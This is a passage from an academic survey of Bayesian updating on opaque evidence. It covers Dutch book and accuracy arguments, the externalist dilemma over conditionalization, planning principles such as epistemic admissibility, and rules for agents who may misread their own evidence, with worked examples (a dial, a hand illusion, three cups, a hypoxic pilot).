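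A bookmaker can profit from this without knowing where the pointer is or what she has learned. Before she looks, the bookmaker pays her 1/2 for a ticket worth 1 if the pointer is in the middle. After she looks, the bookmaker sells it back to her for 2/3. She regards both trades as fair, but she loses 1/6 whatever happens.

Looking also harms her if the bookmaker makes only one offer. Suppose she can buy such a ticket for 0.6 after looking. Her credence will then be 2/3, so she will always buy it. By her prior the ticket is worth only 0.5, so looking gives her an expected loss of 0.1. If she foresees this, she will pay up to 0.1 to avoid free evidence, contrary to Good's theorem. Looking also makes her less accurate about whether the pointer is in the middle. Her expected Brier penalty for that proposition is 0.25 if she keeps her prior and about 0.278 if she looks and conditionalizes.

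Auto-epistemic conditionalization avoids this. She learns {1, 2, 3} exactly when the pointer is at 1 or 2, so she conditionalizes on {1, 2}, and her credence in the middle positions stays at 1/2. After learning {2, 3, 4}, she conditionalizes on {3, 4} with the same result.

### The plan that avoids these losses

The result is general. Zendejas Medina reports that Matthias Hild showed in 1998 that if evidence may be opaque, an agent who plans to conditionalize is open to Dutch books, and only planning to conditionalize auto-epistemically protects against them. Exactly one of the propositions LE₁, …, LEₙ is true, so a bookmaker can use the trades from Lewis's argument with LE in place of E.

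In the hand example, the bookmaker first makes a side bet that pays the agent 0.72 if the hand is an illusion and costs her 0.08 otherwise. The bet is fair because her credence in an illusion is 0.1. If the hand is an illusion, the bookmaker then charges her 0.8 for a ticket on its being real. She loses 0.08 whether or not the hand is an illusion.

These trades are less worrying than the ones with the dial, because they require the bookmaker to sell the ticket only when the hand is an illusion, which the agent can't detect. If the bookmaker offered it for 0.8 whenever the agent seemed to see a hand, she would gain 0.2 with probability 0.4 and lose 0.8 with probability 0.1, breaking even on average. Skyrms's result that conditionalizers are safe was about bookmakers who know no more than the agent. The dial example, unlike the hand example, refutes the extension of that result to opaque evidence.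 Gallow's *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* identifies the assumption that fails in the dial example, which is that the different things an agent might learn are inconsistent with one another.

Schoenfield proves the corresponding result for accuracy. An agent who follows an updating plan adopts the credences cᵢ in exactly those worlds where she learns Eᵢ. Horowitz (2025), in *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, makes the same point about a plan to believe that someone's pet is green if it is a lizard. One doesn't carry out this plan whenever the pet is a lizard, but only when one learns that it is. The expected accuracy of an updating plan is therefore a sum over the worlds in each LEᵢ:

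Σᵢ Σ (w in LEᵢ) C(w) Acc(cᵢ, w).

This is the sum from Greaves and Wallace's argument, with LEᵢ in place of Eᵢ, so the same proof shows that the best plan is to conditionalize on LEᵢ after learning Eᵢ. When all the evidence is transparent, LEᵢ and Eᵢ are equivalent and the plan is ordinary conditionalization.

In a 2018 talk to Oxford's Jowett Society, Nilanjan Das described two conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for a plan to be immune to Dutch books, including weak ones, which risk a loss with no chance of gain. Roughly, a plan is transparent if following it leaves the agent certain of exactly what her evidence is. It is reflective if she can't use it to carry out an inquiry that she is sure will raise her credence in some proposition. A patient who plans to become more confident of recovery whatever her test result may know exactly what the result was, but her plan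 isn't reflective. Conditionalizing isn't transparent in the hand example, and it is neither transparent nor reflective in the dial example.

### Arranging for welcome evidence

Salow argues that externalism would let people deliberately delude themselves. Suppose someone wants to be confident that her colleagues like her, whether or not they do. Talking only to her admirers won't help if she is rational, because she will account for how she chose them. Similarly, a juror who has heard only the prosecution expects an incriminating story and should discount it.

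If the externalist is right about the wall, however, she has a better method. She asks a friend who knows whether she is popular to paint a white wall red if she is, and to shine a red lamp on it if she isn't. She then looks at the wall. If she is popular, she learns that the wall is red and can infer that she is popular. If she isn't, she learns only that the wall looks red, which she expected. So she can get evidence that she is popular but not evidence that she isn't.

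Salow then adds a second illusion to guarantee that the agent gets evidence that she is popular. If she is popular, her friend shows her a red wall and lets her hear a real bird. If not, the friend tosses a coin and replaces either the red wall with a white one under a red lamp or the bird with a convincing flute. Suppose her prior credence that she is popular is 1/2. If she is, she learns that both the wall and the bird are genuine, and becomes certain that she is popular. If the wall is fake, she still learns that the bird is real, which rules out the flute. The remaining possibilities are that she is popular, with a prior of 1/2, and that the wall is fake, with a prior of 1/4, so her credence that she is popular rises to 2/3. It rises by the same amount if the bird is fake.

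Gallow notes that an externalist who conditionalizes can raise her credence in this way as high as she likes. For example, her friend could set the dial's pointer by tossing a coin to choose between the two middle positions if she is popular, or between the two outer positions if she isn't. Each glance doubles the odds she gives to being popular, so ten glances at independently chosen settings would raise her credence from 0.5 to above 0.999, even if she is unpopular.

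An externalist might reply that someone who knows she has arranged for a possible illusion may no longer be able to learn by looking that the wall is red. Salow answers that the chance of an illusion may be as small and remote as it is when people ordinarily look at walls. On the externalist's account, even an ordinary look could provide evidence that the wall is the colour it appears to be, but never evidence that it isn't.

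Another reply is that she needn't become more confident when she can't tell that her evidence has improved. This may work for the wall alone, but it doesn't work for the wall and the bird together, because she knows that whatever happens, her evidence will more strongly support the claim that she is popular.

Salow shows that the connection is general for an idealized agent who forgets nothing, has only finitely many possible bodies of evidence and is certain what each of them supports. She can expect an inquiry to favour one answer only if her evidence sometimes fails to settle what it is, and someone could use any such failure to construct a biased inquiry. Salow takes this as a reason to reject externalism, but acknowledges that this is radical and that some readers will prefer to accept that biased inquiry is possible. That is hard to accept in the case of the wall and the bird, since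 it would let people reassure themselves about anything a cooperative friend happened to know.

### When free evidence is still harmless

Economists have studied the same structures, usually as models of error. Brandenburger, Dekel and Geanakoplos describe players who take information at face value, without considering how it would have differed in other circumstances. The Monty Hall problem is a familiar example. A contestant chooses door 1, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door that doesn't hide it, tossing a coin if he could open either. If he opens door 3 and the contestant considers only that the prize isn't there, her credence in door 1 rises to 1/2. It should stay at 1/3, because the host would have been less likely to open door 3 if the prize were behind door 1 than if it were behind door 2. Externalists don't think that an agent at the dial makes this mistake,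 because she can't tell what she has learned and so can't reason from it as the contestant could.

The mathematics is the same on either interpretation. Geanakoplos, in *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus*, which first circulated in 1989, gives conditions under which free information remains harmless in expectation even if it is opaque:

- Nondelusion: the agent never rules out the actual world.
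- Knowing that you know: in any world she hasn't ruled out, she would learn at least as much as she has in fact learned.
- Nestedness: any two things she might learn either exclude each other or are such that one entails the other.

The hand example satisfies all three. If the agent learns only that she has the experience, she chooses the act that is best on average over a real hand and an illusion. If she learns that the hand is real, she chooses the best act for that case, which does at least as well there as the first act. So overall she does at least as well as if she performed the first act in both cases. Looking also improves her accuracy about the hand, lowering her expected Brier penalty from 0.24 to 0.064, although the auto-epistemic plan would lower it further.

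The dial violates the last two conditions. If the pointer is at 2, she learns {1, 2, 3}, which rules out 4 but not 3. If it were at 3, she would learn {2, 3, 4}, which doesn't rule out 4. The propositions {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4} also overlap without either entailing the other.

An externalist could try to keep free evidence harmless by accepting the case of the deceived perceiver and rejecting that of the unmarked clock. But the wall and bird cases satisfy nestedness only when taken separately. When the agent faces both, her evidence may leave open "white wall and bird" and "red wall and bird", or it may leave open "red wall and bird" and "red wall and flute". These two possible bodies of evidence overlap, but neither entails the other. If her prior that she is popular is 1/2, she will again buy a ticket on it for 0.6 whatever happens, at an expected loss of 0.1. To avoid this, the externalist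 would have to deny that looking and listening can each provide their usual evidence when the agent does both. In *Externalism and the Value of Information*, Das also finds a tension between externalism and the principle that it is rational to gather free evidence and use it.

### The dilemma for externalists

Zendejas Medina states the resulting dilemma for externalists, who believe that a rational agent can be unsure what she has learned. If all evidence is transparent, the standard arguments support conditionalizing on E, which is then equivalent to LE. If some evidence is opaque, the generalized arguments support conditionalizing on LE itself. Either way, a rational agent becomes certain of what her evidence is.

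Schoenfield argues that if rational updating maximizes expected accuracy, an agent who learns P ought to be certain that she learned it. Giving up planning in favour of Hedden's approach doesn't obviously avoid this conclusion, since Das proves a similar result in *Accuracy and Urprior Conditionalization* for agents who update an initial credence function on their total evidence.

Aaron Bronfman has suggested comparing only plans that the agent can carry out, which might exclude auto-epistemic conditionalization. Schoenfield replies that this makes the rational response depend on the agent's abilities, or on her possibly mistaken beliefs about them. A parent who reasonably but wrongly expected to be certain, whatever the evidence, that her child was the best player on the team could then be required to be certain of it. Schoenfield adds that the standard arguments are about ideal reasoners,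 who draw every logical consequence of what they learn. Such a reasoner could also, on learning any proposition P, conditionalize on having learned P. But the comparison with logic isn't quite convincing, because P entails its consequences but, if it is opaque, needn't entail that she learned it.

Salow thinks that changing the rule also has a drawback. In the dial case, the auto-epistemic agent keeps a credence of 1/2 in the middle positions, although she knows that her evidence, whichever it is, supports them to degree 2/3. An externalist who conditionalizes on E can keep her credences in line with her evidence while remaining unsure what that evidence is, but she then departs from the plan she judged best before learning it.

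## Which plans an agent must carry out after learning

The externalist's dilemma depends on an assumption about which plans an agent must carry out. An agent can't be required to carry out every plan that is best in advance, since nobody is required to follow the omniscience plan. Zendejas Medina argues that an externalist who correctly identifies which plans an agent must carry out can keep conditionalization.

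### Two ways to draw the line

Zendejas Medina calls a conditional plan admissible if, after learning, a rational agent carries out whichever plan with that condition she judged best beforehand. Suppose that E is the strongest thing she learns, and LE is the proposition that she learns E. Two principles would each exclude the omniscience plan:

- Epistemic admissibility: she carries out the plan she judged best for E.
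- Auto-epistemic admissibility: she carries out the plan she judged best for LE.

The omniscience plan has a separate condition for every complete way the world might be. The first principle doesn't require the agent to follow this plan, because she has not learned which condition is true. The second doesn't require it either, because the plan prescribes different credences in worlds where she learns the same thing.

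The two principles require the same plans when evidence is transparent. The patient learns that her result is positive exactly when it is positive, so the best plan for a positive result is also the best plan for learning of one. The principles require different plans in the hand example, where the agent has a prior of 0.4 that she will see a real hand and 0.1 that she will experience an illusion, in which case she learns only that she has the experience. Suppose she can accept a bet that wins 1 if the hand is real and loses 2 if it isn't.

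| Condition of the plan | Best credence in a hand | Best response to the bet |
|---|---|---|
| She has the experience | 0.8 | Accept (expected gain 0.4) |
| She learns only that she has the experience | 0 | Refuse (accepting would lose 2) |

If the hand is an illusion, both conditions are true. Epistemic admissibility requires her to have credence 0.8 and take the bet, while auto-epistemic admissibility requires her to be certain that there is no hand and refuse the bet. The generalized arguments for auto-epistemic conditionalization rely on auto-epistemic admissibility, so an externalist who rejects that principle can accept their mathematics and still deny their conclusion.

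### The poker player

Zendejas Medina supports the first principle with an example from poker. Before the next card is dealt, a player correctly concludes that the best plan is to raise if she holds the strongest cards at the table. When the card comes, she does hold the strongest cards, but she can't see the other players' cards, and their betting suggests that someone holds stronger ones. She isn't irrational if she doesn't raise. The natural explanation is that she hasn't learned that the condition of her plan is met, though Horowitz thinks the case is better described in terms of a rational player's dispositions.

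The agent with the illusion is in a similar position. She has learned that she has the experience, but not that this is all she has learned. So she doesn't have to carry out the plan she made for the case in which she learns only that she has the experience.

Epistemic admissibility also follows from two more basic principles:

- Irrelevance: if what a rational agent learns rules out no worlds in which p is true, her preferences among plans for p stay the same.
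- Implementation: if, after learning, she prefers one plan for p to every other plan for p that she can carry out, and her evidence entails p, she does what that plan prescribes.

Irrelevance connects an agent's preferences at two times, whereas Implementation concerns a single time and resembles the requirement to take the means to one's ends. For example, if she prefers a raincoat to an umbrella for rain, and her evidence entails that it is raining, Implementation requires her to take the raincoat.

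Now suppose she learns E. This rules out only worlds in which E is false, so by Irrelevance she still ranks the plans for E as she did before. Her evidence entails E, so by Implementation she carries out the one she ranked highest.

The same reasoning doesn't establish auto-epistemic admissibility. If people learn only truths, then E is true in every world where the agent learns it, so learning E rules out none of those worlds and she still ranks the plans for LE as before. But if E is opaque, it may not entail LE, and then Implementation doesn't apply. During the illusion, she may still think that she should refuse the bet if she has learned only that she has the experience. She can't use that plan in deciding, because what she has learned doesn't rule out that the hand is real and that she has learned more.

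Greaves and Wallace exclude the omniscience plan because it requires a response to information the agent doesn't have. Zendejas Medina adds that this reason counts against the second principle too, because an agent who had to become certain that there is no hand while experiencing the illusion would face the same demand.

### Comparing plans for one condition

We still have to show that conditionalizing is the best plan for E. The standard arguments compare full plans, whose conditions can't overlap, but pieces of opaque evidence can overlap. In the hand example, "credence 0.8 if I have the experience, credence 1 if I have a hand" isn't a full plan, because it prescribes two different credences if the hand is real.

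Zendejas Medina therefore compares plans for one condition at a time, and makes three assumptions about the agent's preferences:

- Reflexivity: every conditional plan is at least as good as itself.
- Conditional completeness: of any two plans with the same condition, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- Conditional dominance: suppose p₁, …, pₙ cover every case without overlapping. If doing aᵢ given pᵢ is at least as good as doing bᵢ given pᵢ, for every i, then the full plan made up of the a's is at least as good as the full plan made up of the b's.

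Conditional dominance is a version of Savage's sure-thing principle. If an umbrella is better than a raincoat for rain, and sunglasses are better than a cap for dry weather, then "umbrella if it rains, sunglasses if not" is better than "raincoat if it rains, cap if not."

A further assumption is that she ranks full plans by their expected value. Write V(a, w) for the value of a in world w, which is utility if a is an act and accuracy if a is a set of credences. These assumptions imply the conditional expectation lemma:

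If C(E) > 0 and the agent finds act a at least as good as act b given E, then the expected value of a, calculated with C(· | E), is at least as high as that of b.

To prove it, suppose that she finds a given E at least as good as b given E. By reflexivity, doing a given not-E is at least as good as itself. E and not-E cover every case without overlapping, so by conditional dominance "a if E, a if not" is at least as good as "b if E, a if not." She ranks full plans by expected value, so

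Σ (w in E) C(w) V(a, w) + Σ (w not in E) C(w) V(a, w) ≥ Σ (w in E) C(w) V(b, w) + Σ (w not in E) C(w) V(a, w).

The second sum is the same on both sides. Subtract it and divide by C(E), as in the earlier proof that a conditionalizing agent keeps her plans. Since C(w | E) is zero outside E, the result is

Σ (over all w) C(w | E) V(a, w) ≥ Σ (over all w) C(w | E) V(b, w),

which is what the lemma states.

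The full plans in this proof have only two conditions, E and not-E, and not-E need not be something the agent could learn. The proof therefore doesn't require that the things she could learn exclude one another.

### Two arguments for conditionalization

The argument from accuracy assumes a strictly proper measure of accuracy. Suppose conditionalizing were not the best plan for E. By conditional completeness, adopting some other credence function c* given E would be at least as good as adopting C(· | E) given E. By the lemma, the expected accuracy of c*, calculated using C(· | E), would then be at least as high as that of C(· | E) itself, which strict propriety rules out. So conditionalizing is the best plan for E, and by epistemic admissibility a rational agent who learns E conditionalizes on it.

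The practical argument uses only plans for action. Suppose that on learning E the agent adopts credence q in A, while her prior conditional credence C(A | E) is a different number p. She can either buy a ticket for q that is worth 1 if A is true and nothing otherwise, or decline. By C(· | E), buying has an expected value of p − q, which isn't zero. So by the lemma and completeness, she strictly preferred one of the two plans for E before learning, and epistemic admissibility requires her to carry it out. But with credence q she considers the price fair, so she may either buy or decline.

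For example, suppose the agent seems to see a hand and adopts credence 0.5, not 0.8, that it is real. Before opening her eyes, she strictly preferred to buy a ticket on the hand for 0.5 if she had this experience, since the ticket is worth 0.8 in that case. Now she doesn't care whether she buys it.

The agent may never get an offer like this. Zendejas Medina replies, as Lewis did about Dutch books, that the bet only exposes a fault already in her preferences. She values the same transaction differently before and after learning E, although E was the condition she had planned for.

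Neither argument assumes that E is transparent. The practical argument has the advantage of not relying on the controversial idea that beliefs are rational because they promote accuracy. The accuracy argument will appeal more to those who think that facts about rational belief explain facts about rational action, rather than the reverse.

Zendejas Medina also thinks conditionalizing on E fits better with the idea that people should believe what their evidence supports. The fact that it is raining is poor evidence that an agent has any information about the weather, since it often rains without her knowing. But if she conditionalizes on having learned that it is raining, she becomes certain that she has such information. An internalist could reply that she will usually notice that she has learned something about the weather. But then what she noticed is part of her evidence, and conditionalizing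 on E already takes it into account.

### Is the requirement too internalist?

Externalists think that people can be subject to rational requirements without being in a position to know it. Zendejas Medina argues that externalists can consistently excuse an agent from carrying out a plan when she hasn't learned that its condition holds, because plans differ from rules of rationality, which can apply to her whether or not she knows that they do. A plan is her own commitment, like an intention, and it commits her to a particular act only in combination with what she has learned. Similarly, wanting to drink gin doesn't require someone to want what is in her glass, even if it is gin, unless she knows that it is.

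Under externalism, an agent may learn E without learning that she has learned it. Epistemic admissibility then requires her to carry out her plan for E, even though she can't be certain that it does.

That raises the worry that conditionalization gives her no guidance. During the illusion, she can't tell whether she should conditionalize on having the experience or on having a hand. Zendejas Medina replies that what is best from her perspective can differ from what she can know is best from her perspective, because her perspective includes her evidence and she is unsure what that evidence is. Other Bayesian norms have the same limitation. If someone's credences violate the probability axioms, some other set of credences is certain to be more accurate, but they may not know this if they don't know what their own credences are.

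This is a fair reply to anyone who accepts those norms. She also doesn't need to identify her evidence to respond to it. For example, a person who seems to see a hand normally becomes confident that there is one without first classifying her evidence.

### Why stick to any plan?

Zendejas Medina requires an agent to carry out a plan only if she learns that its condition holds and nothing more. If she learns more, she may reconsider. For example, if she plans to sell her lottery ticket to anyone who offers $100, and then learns both that someone has offered $100 and that the ticket has won, she should keep it.

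To defend the requirement in that case, Zendejas Medina imagines someone who says on Monday that a raincoat is the better choice for rain, but takes an umbrella on Tuesday. When a friend asks why, she explains that on Monday she didn't know it would rain, and that she changed her mind on Tuesday morning when she learned it was raining. The friend is puzzled, because the fact that it is raining can't be a reason to revise a plan for what to do if it rains.

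The friend's objection shows only that the rain can't justify the change. If the woman had said that she now finds umbrellas more convenient, the friend would have had no complaint about her reasoning, and on Hedden's view that only an agent's present state matters, she would need no further justification. Zendejas Medina concedes that there is no argument here against general scepticism about carrying out plans, and says the disagreement is over Irrelevance, which such a sceptic would reject. Defenders of auto-epistemic conditionalization also need some requirement of this kind, so the concession doesn't favour them.

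### Back to the dial

The dial is a harder case for epistemic admissibility than the hand. Zendejas Medina doesn't discuss the dial, so the calculation and replies below are inferences from the view. The agent learns {1, 2, 3} if the pointer is in the left half and {2, 3, 4} if it is in the right half. She can then pay 0.6 for a ticket worth 1 if the pointer is at 2 or 3. The table shows her gain at each position under four full plans.

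| Plan | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy if the pointer is at 1, 2 or 3 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Buy if the pointer is at 2, 3 or 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.05 |
| Always buy | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Never buy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Buying is the best plan for both {1, 2, 3} (first row) and {2, 3, 4} (second row), so epistemic admissibility requires her to buy whichever of the two she learns. She therefore always buys, and her expected loss is 0.1.

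Her preferences don't contradict one another. Conditional dominance combines plans only if their conditions don't overlap, and {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4} share the two middle positions. Each conditional plan is worthwhile only because of the gains at 2 and 3, which together contribute 0.2 to its value. Adding the two plans' expected gains counts that 0.2 twice, so the correct total is 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.2 = −0.1.

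The example shows that the new arguments establish less than the standard ones. Conditionalizing is still guaranteed to be the best response to each thing the agent might learn, but always conditionalizing is guaranteed to be the best full plan only when evidence is transparent. The same is true of accuracy. By the lemma, conditionalizing is the most accurate plan for {1, 2, 3} and for {2, 3, 4}, yet an agent who always conditionalizes expects to be less accurate about the middle positions than if she had never looked.

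Whether she is dynamically consistent depends on which situation she planned for. If she planned for {1, 2, 3} being true, she planned to buy and still wants to. If she planned for learning {1, 2, 3}, she planned not to buy, because the pointer must then be at 1 or 2, but now she wants to buy.

The friend who asked about umbrellas might also ask the agent why she bought a ticket after saying that never buying was better than always buying. The agent says that she learned {1, 2, 3}. But she knew that she would learn either {1, 2, 3} or {2, 3, 4} and would buy in both cases, so it is hard to see how learning one of them could justify the purchase. The agent can't answer as the poker player did, because "never buy" has no condition that she might have failed to learn.

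An externalist could reply that the agent at the dial has learned more than she had planned for. On learning {1, 2, 3} she rules out position 4, where buying loses 0.6, and Irrelevance lets her revise a plan when she rules out some of the worlds it covers. The principles do allow this, but the agent knows beforehand that she will learn something that makes her buy, whereas the lottery player who kept her ticket could not foresee learning that it had won.

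Salow's example of the wall and the bird makes it hard for an externalist to deny that evidence ever overlaps in this way. The better answer is to accept the loss and say that the agent should refuse to look, or bind herself not to buy, but that if she does neither, buying is still the rational response to what she has learned. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne said something similar about Eve and her apple. It is harder to say here because this agent, unlike Eve, has a best policy, which is easy to describe and requires no knowledge of her own evidence. Someone who accepts this answer keeps conditionalization for opaque evidence but gives up the idea that a rational agent can always endorse in advance how she will respond to free evidence.

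### Internalist arguments from planning

Internalists have used planning for belief to argue in the other direction. In *Epistemic Planning, Epistemic Internalism, and Luminosity*, Schafer (2017) imagines designing a creature that can regulate how it forms beliefs by adopting plans, and can share those plans with others to coordinate. People's judgements about which beliefs are rational seem to serve much the same purposes. If so, limits on sensible planning may explain limits on what rationality can require.

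One such limit is that planning to act differently in two situations is pointless if nothing one does will ever be sensitive to the difference. Suppose someone plans to trust her senses in normal conditions but not when a demon is giving her experiences that seem exactly the same. She knows she will react alike in both cases, so the plan is irrational.

In *Internalism without Luminosity*, Schoenfield (2015) objected to an earlier version of this argument. If an agent must always be able to tell apart the situations her plan distinguishes, she can't even adopt the plan "go to the shop if there is no milk in the fridge", because a hologram of milk might fool her. Planning around whether there appears to be milk would help only if she could always know how things appear to her. Williamson and others deny that any interesting condition is "luminous", meaning that whoever is in it is in a position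 to know that she is. If she only has to be able to tell the situations apart sometimes, plans about the fridge are acceptable, and so are many other plans that depend on external facts.

In reply, Schafer suggests that ordinary plans contain an unstated restriction to normal circumstances. Someone who plans to water the garden if it doesn't rain hasn't planned to water it on a dry day when she believes it has rained. If she insisted that her plan applied no matter what, she would be committed to watering the garden in that case too, which she knows she won't do. Schafer concludes that an unrestricted plan may distinguish two situations only if the agent could always tell them apart. This form of internalism doesn't require any conditions to be luminous. If none are, every plan should have the restriction.

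This constraint doesn't settle the dispute with Zendejas Medina over the hand example. An agent who conditionalizes has credence 1 if the hand is real and 0.8 if it is an illusion, so her credences are sensitive to the difference. An internalist will say that no real person's credences could be sensitive to it, since the two experiences feel the same. But this objection depends on the original disagreement about whether evidence can differ when experiences don't, which a rule about planning can't resolve.

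Schoenfield's own argument concerns what happens when people adopt plans. Paul Revere plans to light one lantern if the British come by land and two if they come by sea. When someone mentions that the British may use decoys, his friends start to doubt the plan. Everyone expects that if Revere adopts it, he will act on how things look to him, which will lead to the wrong signal if decoys are likely. So it would be silly to reply that the plan depends on how the British are really coming and not on how they seem to be coming.

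Following the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood, Schoenfield generalizes this to all plans. Someone who plans to add salt when the water boils will add it when the water appears to her to be boiling, because the appearance is a more immediate cause of her action than the boiling. So if she adopts a plan that depends on external facts, she should expect to conform to another plan that depends only on her mental states. She should adopt the first plan only if she expects good results from conforming to the second. This requires only an ordinary view of how people come to act, not special knowledge of her own mind.

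Externalism therefore offers a planner little help against scepticism. Suppose one person plans to believe a wall is red if it looks red and she has no reason for doubt, and another plans to believe it is red if she would thereby know that it is. They will end up with the same beliefs about most walls, and deception will fool them both. So the second planner, like the first, has to think beforehand that a wall that looks red is probably red. Schoenfield also suggests that, if the purpose of blame is to change how people form beliefs, there is no use in blaming someone who did her best to follow a good plan and was misled by appearances, since following it again would have the same result.

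In the hand example, suppose an agent plans to be certain that she has a hand whenever she really has one, and expects this plan to make her certain whenever she seems to see a hand. Her expected Brier penalty is then 0.1. She could reduce it to 0.08 by planning instead to have credence 0.8 whenever she seems to see a hand.

Schoenfield doesn't conclude that plans that depend on external facts are flawed, so the argument is compatible with epistemic admissibility. But it suggests that people will often fail to meet that requirement. An agent who responds only to how things look will have the same credence whether the hand is real or an illusion. Conditionalization prescribes 1 in one case and 0.8 in the other, so her credence will differ from the prescribed one in at least one case, and she won't be able to tell when this happens.

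## Judging update plans by how they would be carried out

If people often fail to do what conditionalization prescribes, it matters whether we judge a rule by the results of following it or by the results of trying to follow it. Schultheis's *Accurate Updating* distinguishes following an update rule, which means ending up with the credences it prescribes, from adopting it, which means planning to follow it. Suppose an agent who has adopted conditionalization glances at the unmarked clock. Her evidence is "52 to 54", but she takes it to be "53 to 55" and conditionalizes on that, so she fails to follow the rule she adopted.

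### The pilot who may be short of oxygen

Miriam Schoenfield used this distinction in *Bridging Rationality and Accuracy* (2015) to argue that the best plan to make can differ from the best plan to follow. As Horowitz explains it, someone who is always late and needs to leave at 10:15 should plan to leave at 10.

The main example is a pilot in a small unpressurized plane who wants to know whether she has enough fuel to reach Paris. She reads the gauges, does the calculation and correctly concludes that she has. Then the altimeter shows that she is high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that can impair reasoning without the person noticing. Her altitude has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank, so if she conditionalizes on everything she has learned, she stays confident that she has enough.

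But a pilot who tries to do this may misread a gauge or make an arithmetic mistake. Suppose that pilots at this altitude reach the right answer 70% of the time. If she plans to be certain of whatever answer she reaches, her expected Brier penalty is 0.3. If she plans to suspend judgement, with a credence of 0.5, it is 0.25. Suspending judgement is also easy, even for a pilot short of oxygen. Planning to have credence 0.7 in her answer would be better still, with an expected penalty of 0.21, if she could carry out that plan reliably.

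### Gallow's rule

Gallow gives a general rule for agents who may respond to the wrong evidence, and compares such an agent to someone in a windowless room with a screen and four buttons. When a number appears on the screen, she tries to press the matching button. Each button sets her credences differently, and her credences are displayed outside the room. Her hands shake, so she sometimes presses a neighbouring button without noticing. She can't control which button she will press, but she can decide in advance what each button will do.

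Let LEⱼ be the proposition that experience teaches her Eⱼ and nothing more, and let Uᵢ be the proposition that she adopts the credences she planned for Eᵢ. If she never slips, Uᵢ is true exactly when LEᵢ is. Gallow's rule for the credences Cᵢ that she should plan for Eᵢ is

Cᵢ(H) = Σⱼ C(H | LEⱼ) × C(LEⱼ | Uᵢ).

The agent considers what experience may really have taught her, given that she is responding as though it had taught her Eᵢ. She then averages the credences that would be right for each possibility.

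To see why this maximizes expected accuracy, suppose her chance of a slip depends only on what experience teaches her. The expected accuracy of her plan is then

Σᵢ Σⱼ Σ (w in LEⱼ) C(w) × C(Uᵢ | LEⱼ) × Acc(Cᵢ, w).

For w in LEⱼ, C(w) equals C(LEⱼ) × C(w | LEⱼ). Also, C(LEⱼ) × C(Uᵢ | LEⱼ) equals C(Uᵢ) × C(LEⱼ | Uᵢ), since both are her credence that LEⱼ and Uᵢ are true together. Her expected accuracy is therefore

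Σᵢ C(Uᵢ) × Σ (over all w) [Σⱼ C(w | LEⱼ) × C(LEⱼ | Uᵢ)] × Acc(Cᵢ, w).

Each Cᵢ appears in only one term. The expression in square brackets is a probability function, so by strict propriety the best choice of Cᵢ is that function, which is what the rule prescribes.

If the agent is certain that she won't slip, C(LEᵢ | Uᵢ) is 1 and the rule reduces to auto-epistemic conditionalization. Gallow holds that Schoenfield's later theorem in favour of auto-epistemic conditionalization applies only to agents who are certain they won't slip.

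Gallow's example is another version of the game with three cups. The player has guessed that the ball is under cup 2. Her opponent will show her that one of the other cups is empty, and she may respond as though she had seen the wrong one. Her prior credences are as follows:

| What she learns and how she responds | Ball under 1 | Ball under 2 | Ball under 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns "not 1", responds correctly | 0 | 1/12 | 4/12 |
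| Learns "not 1", responds as if to "not 3" | 0 | 1/12 | 0 |
| Learns "not 3", responds as if to "not 1" | 0 | 1/12 | 0 |
| Learns "not 3", responds correctly | 4/12 | 1/12 | 0 |

If she conditionalizes on "not 1" or on "not 3", her credence in cup 2 rises from 1/3 to 1/2, so she violates Reflection, as in the dial case. Suppose instead that she uses Gallow's rule and responds as if to "not 1". The table gives a probability of 5/6 that she really learned "not 1" and 1/6 that she learned "not 3". If she learned "not 1", her credences in the three cups would be 0, 1/3 and 2/3. If she learned "not 3", they would be 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Averaging these with the table's probabilities as weights gives 1/9, 1/3 and 5/9, so her credence in cup 2 doesn't change.

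But the credence of 1/9 in cup 1 is too high. In the table, she never responds as if to "not 1" when the ball is under cup 1, because she slips only when it is under cup 2. The proof assumed that her chance of a slip depends only on what she learns, but here it also depends on where the ball is. The best credences for this response, by her prior, are 0, 1/3 and 2/3. These have an expected Brier penalty of about 0.444 over the three cups, compared with 0.469 for Gallow's rule and 0.5 for conditionalization.

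Gallow's rule always satisfies Reflection, since weighting each Cᵢ(H) by C(Uᵢ) and adding them up gives C(H). An agent who uses it can't arrange an inquiry that she expects to make her more confident that she is popular. She can still be unsure what her evidence is. In Gallow's simplified clock, the hand has four possible positions. The agent responds correctly 80% of the time, and 10% of the time she responds as if the hand were at one neighbouring position, with another 10% for the other neighbour. When she responds as if the hand were at 2, she has credence 0.8 that it is there and 0.1 for each neighbour. She becomes certain only that the hand isn't at 4, and of nothing else about it.

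In some cases the agent does not become certain of anything. For example, someone looking at a cloth in dim light may end up with credence 0.7 that it is blue, 0.2 that it is violet and 0.1 that it is green. Given these three credences, Jeffrey's rule agrees with Gallow's approach about her credences in everything else. But Jeffrey took the three as given by experience, whereas Gallow derives them from her opinion of her own reliability.

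### Planning without evidence

Gallow still starts from a list of things that experience might teach. Isaacs and Russell (2022), in *Updating Without Evidence*, start only from how the agent's beliefs vary with the state of the world. They allow her to plan any credences for any state, including credence 1 in every truth. In their simplest models, she makes a guess about which state is actual and adopts the credences she planned for that state. If P(s, t) is the prior probability that the state is s and she guesses t, the best credences to plan for t are

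P(s, t) / Σ (over all states r) P(r, t).

This is the probability of s given that she guesses t. The chance of a mistake can depend on the state, so the formula avoids the problem in the three-cup example if the states specify where the ball is.

In one model, an agent is waiting in a café for an old friend. The next person to come in is equally likely to be her friend or a stranger who looks similar. She always recognizes her friend, but she mistakes the stranger for her friend half the time. An externalist might say that she learns that the person is her friend when that is true, and learns nothing relevant otherwise. The table compares four plans by their expected Brier penalty for the proposition that the person is her friend.

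| Plan | Credence planned for friend | Credence planned for stranger | Penalty if she follows it | Penalty if she adopts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionalize | 1 | 1/2 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Conditionalize auto-epistemically | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Keep her prior | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Best plan to adopt | 2/3 | 0 | 0.056 | 0.167 |

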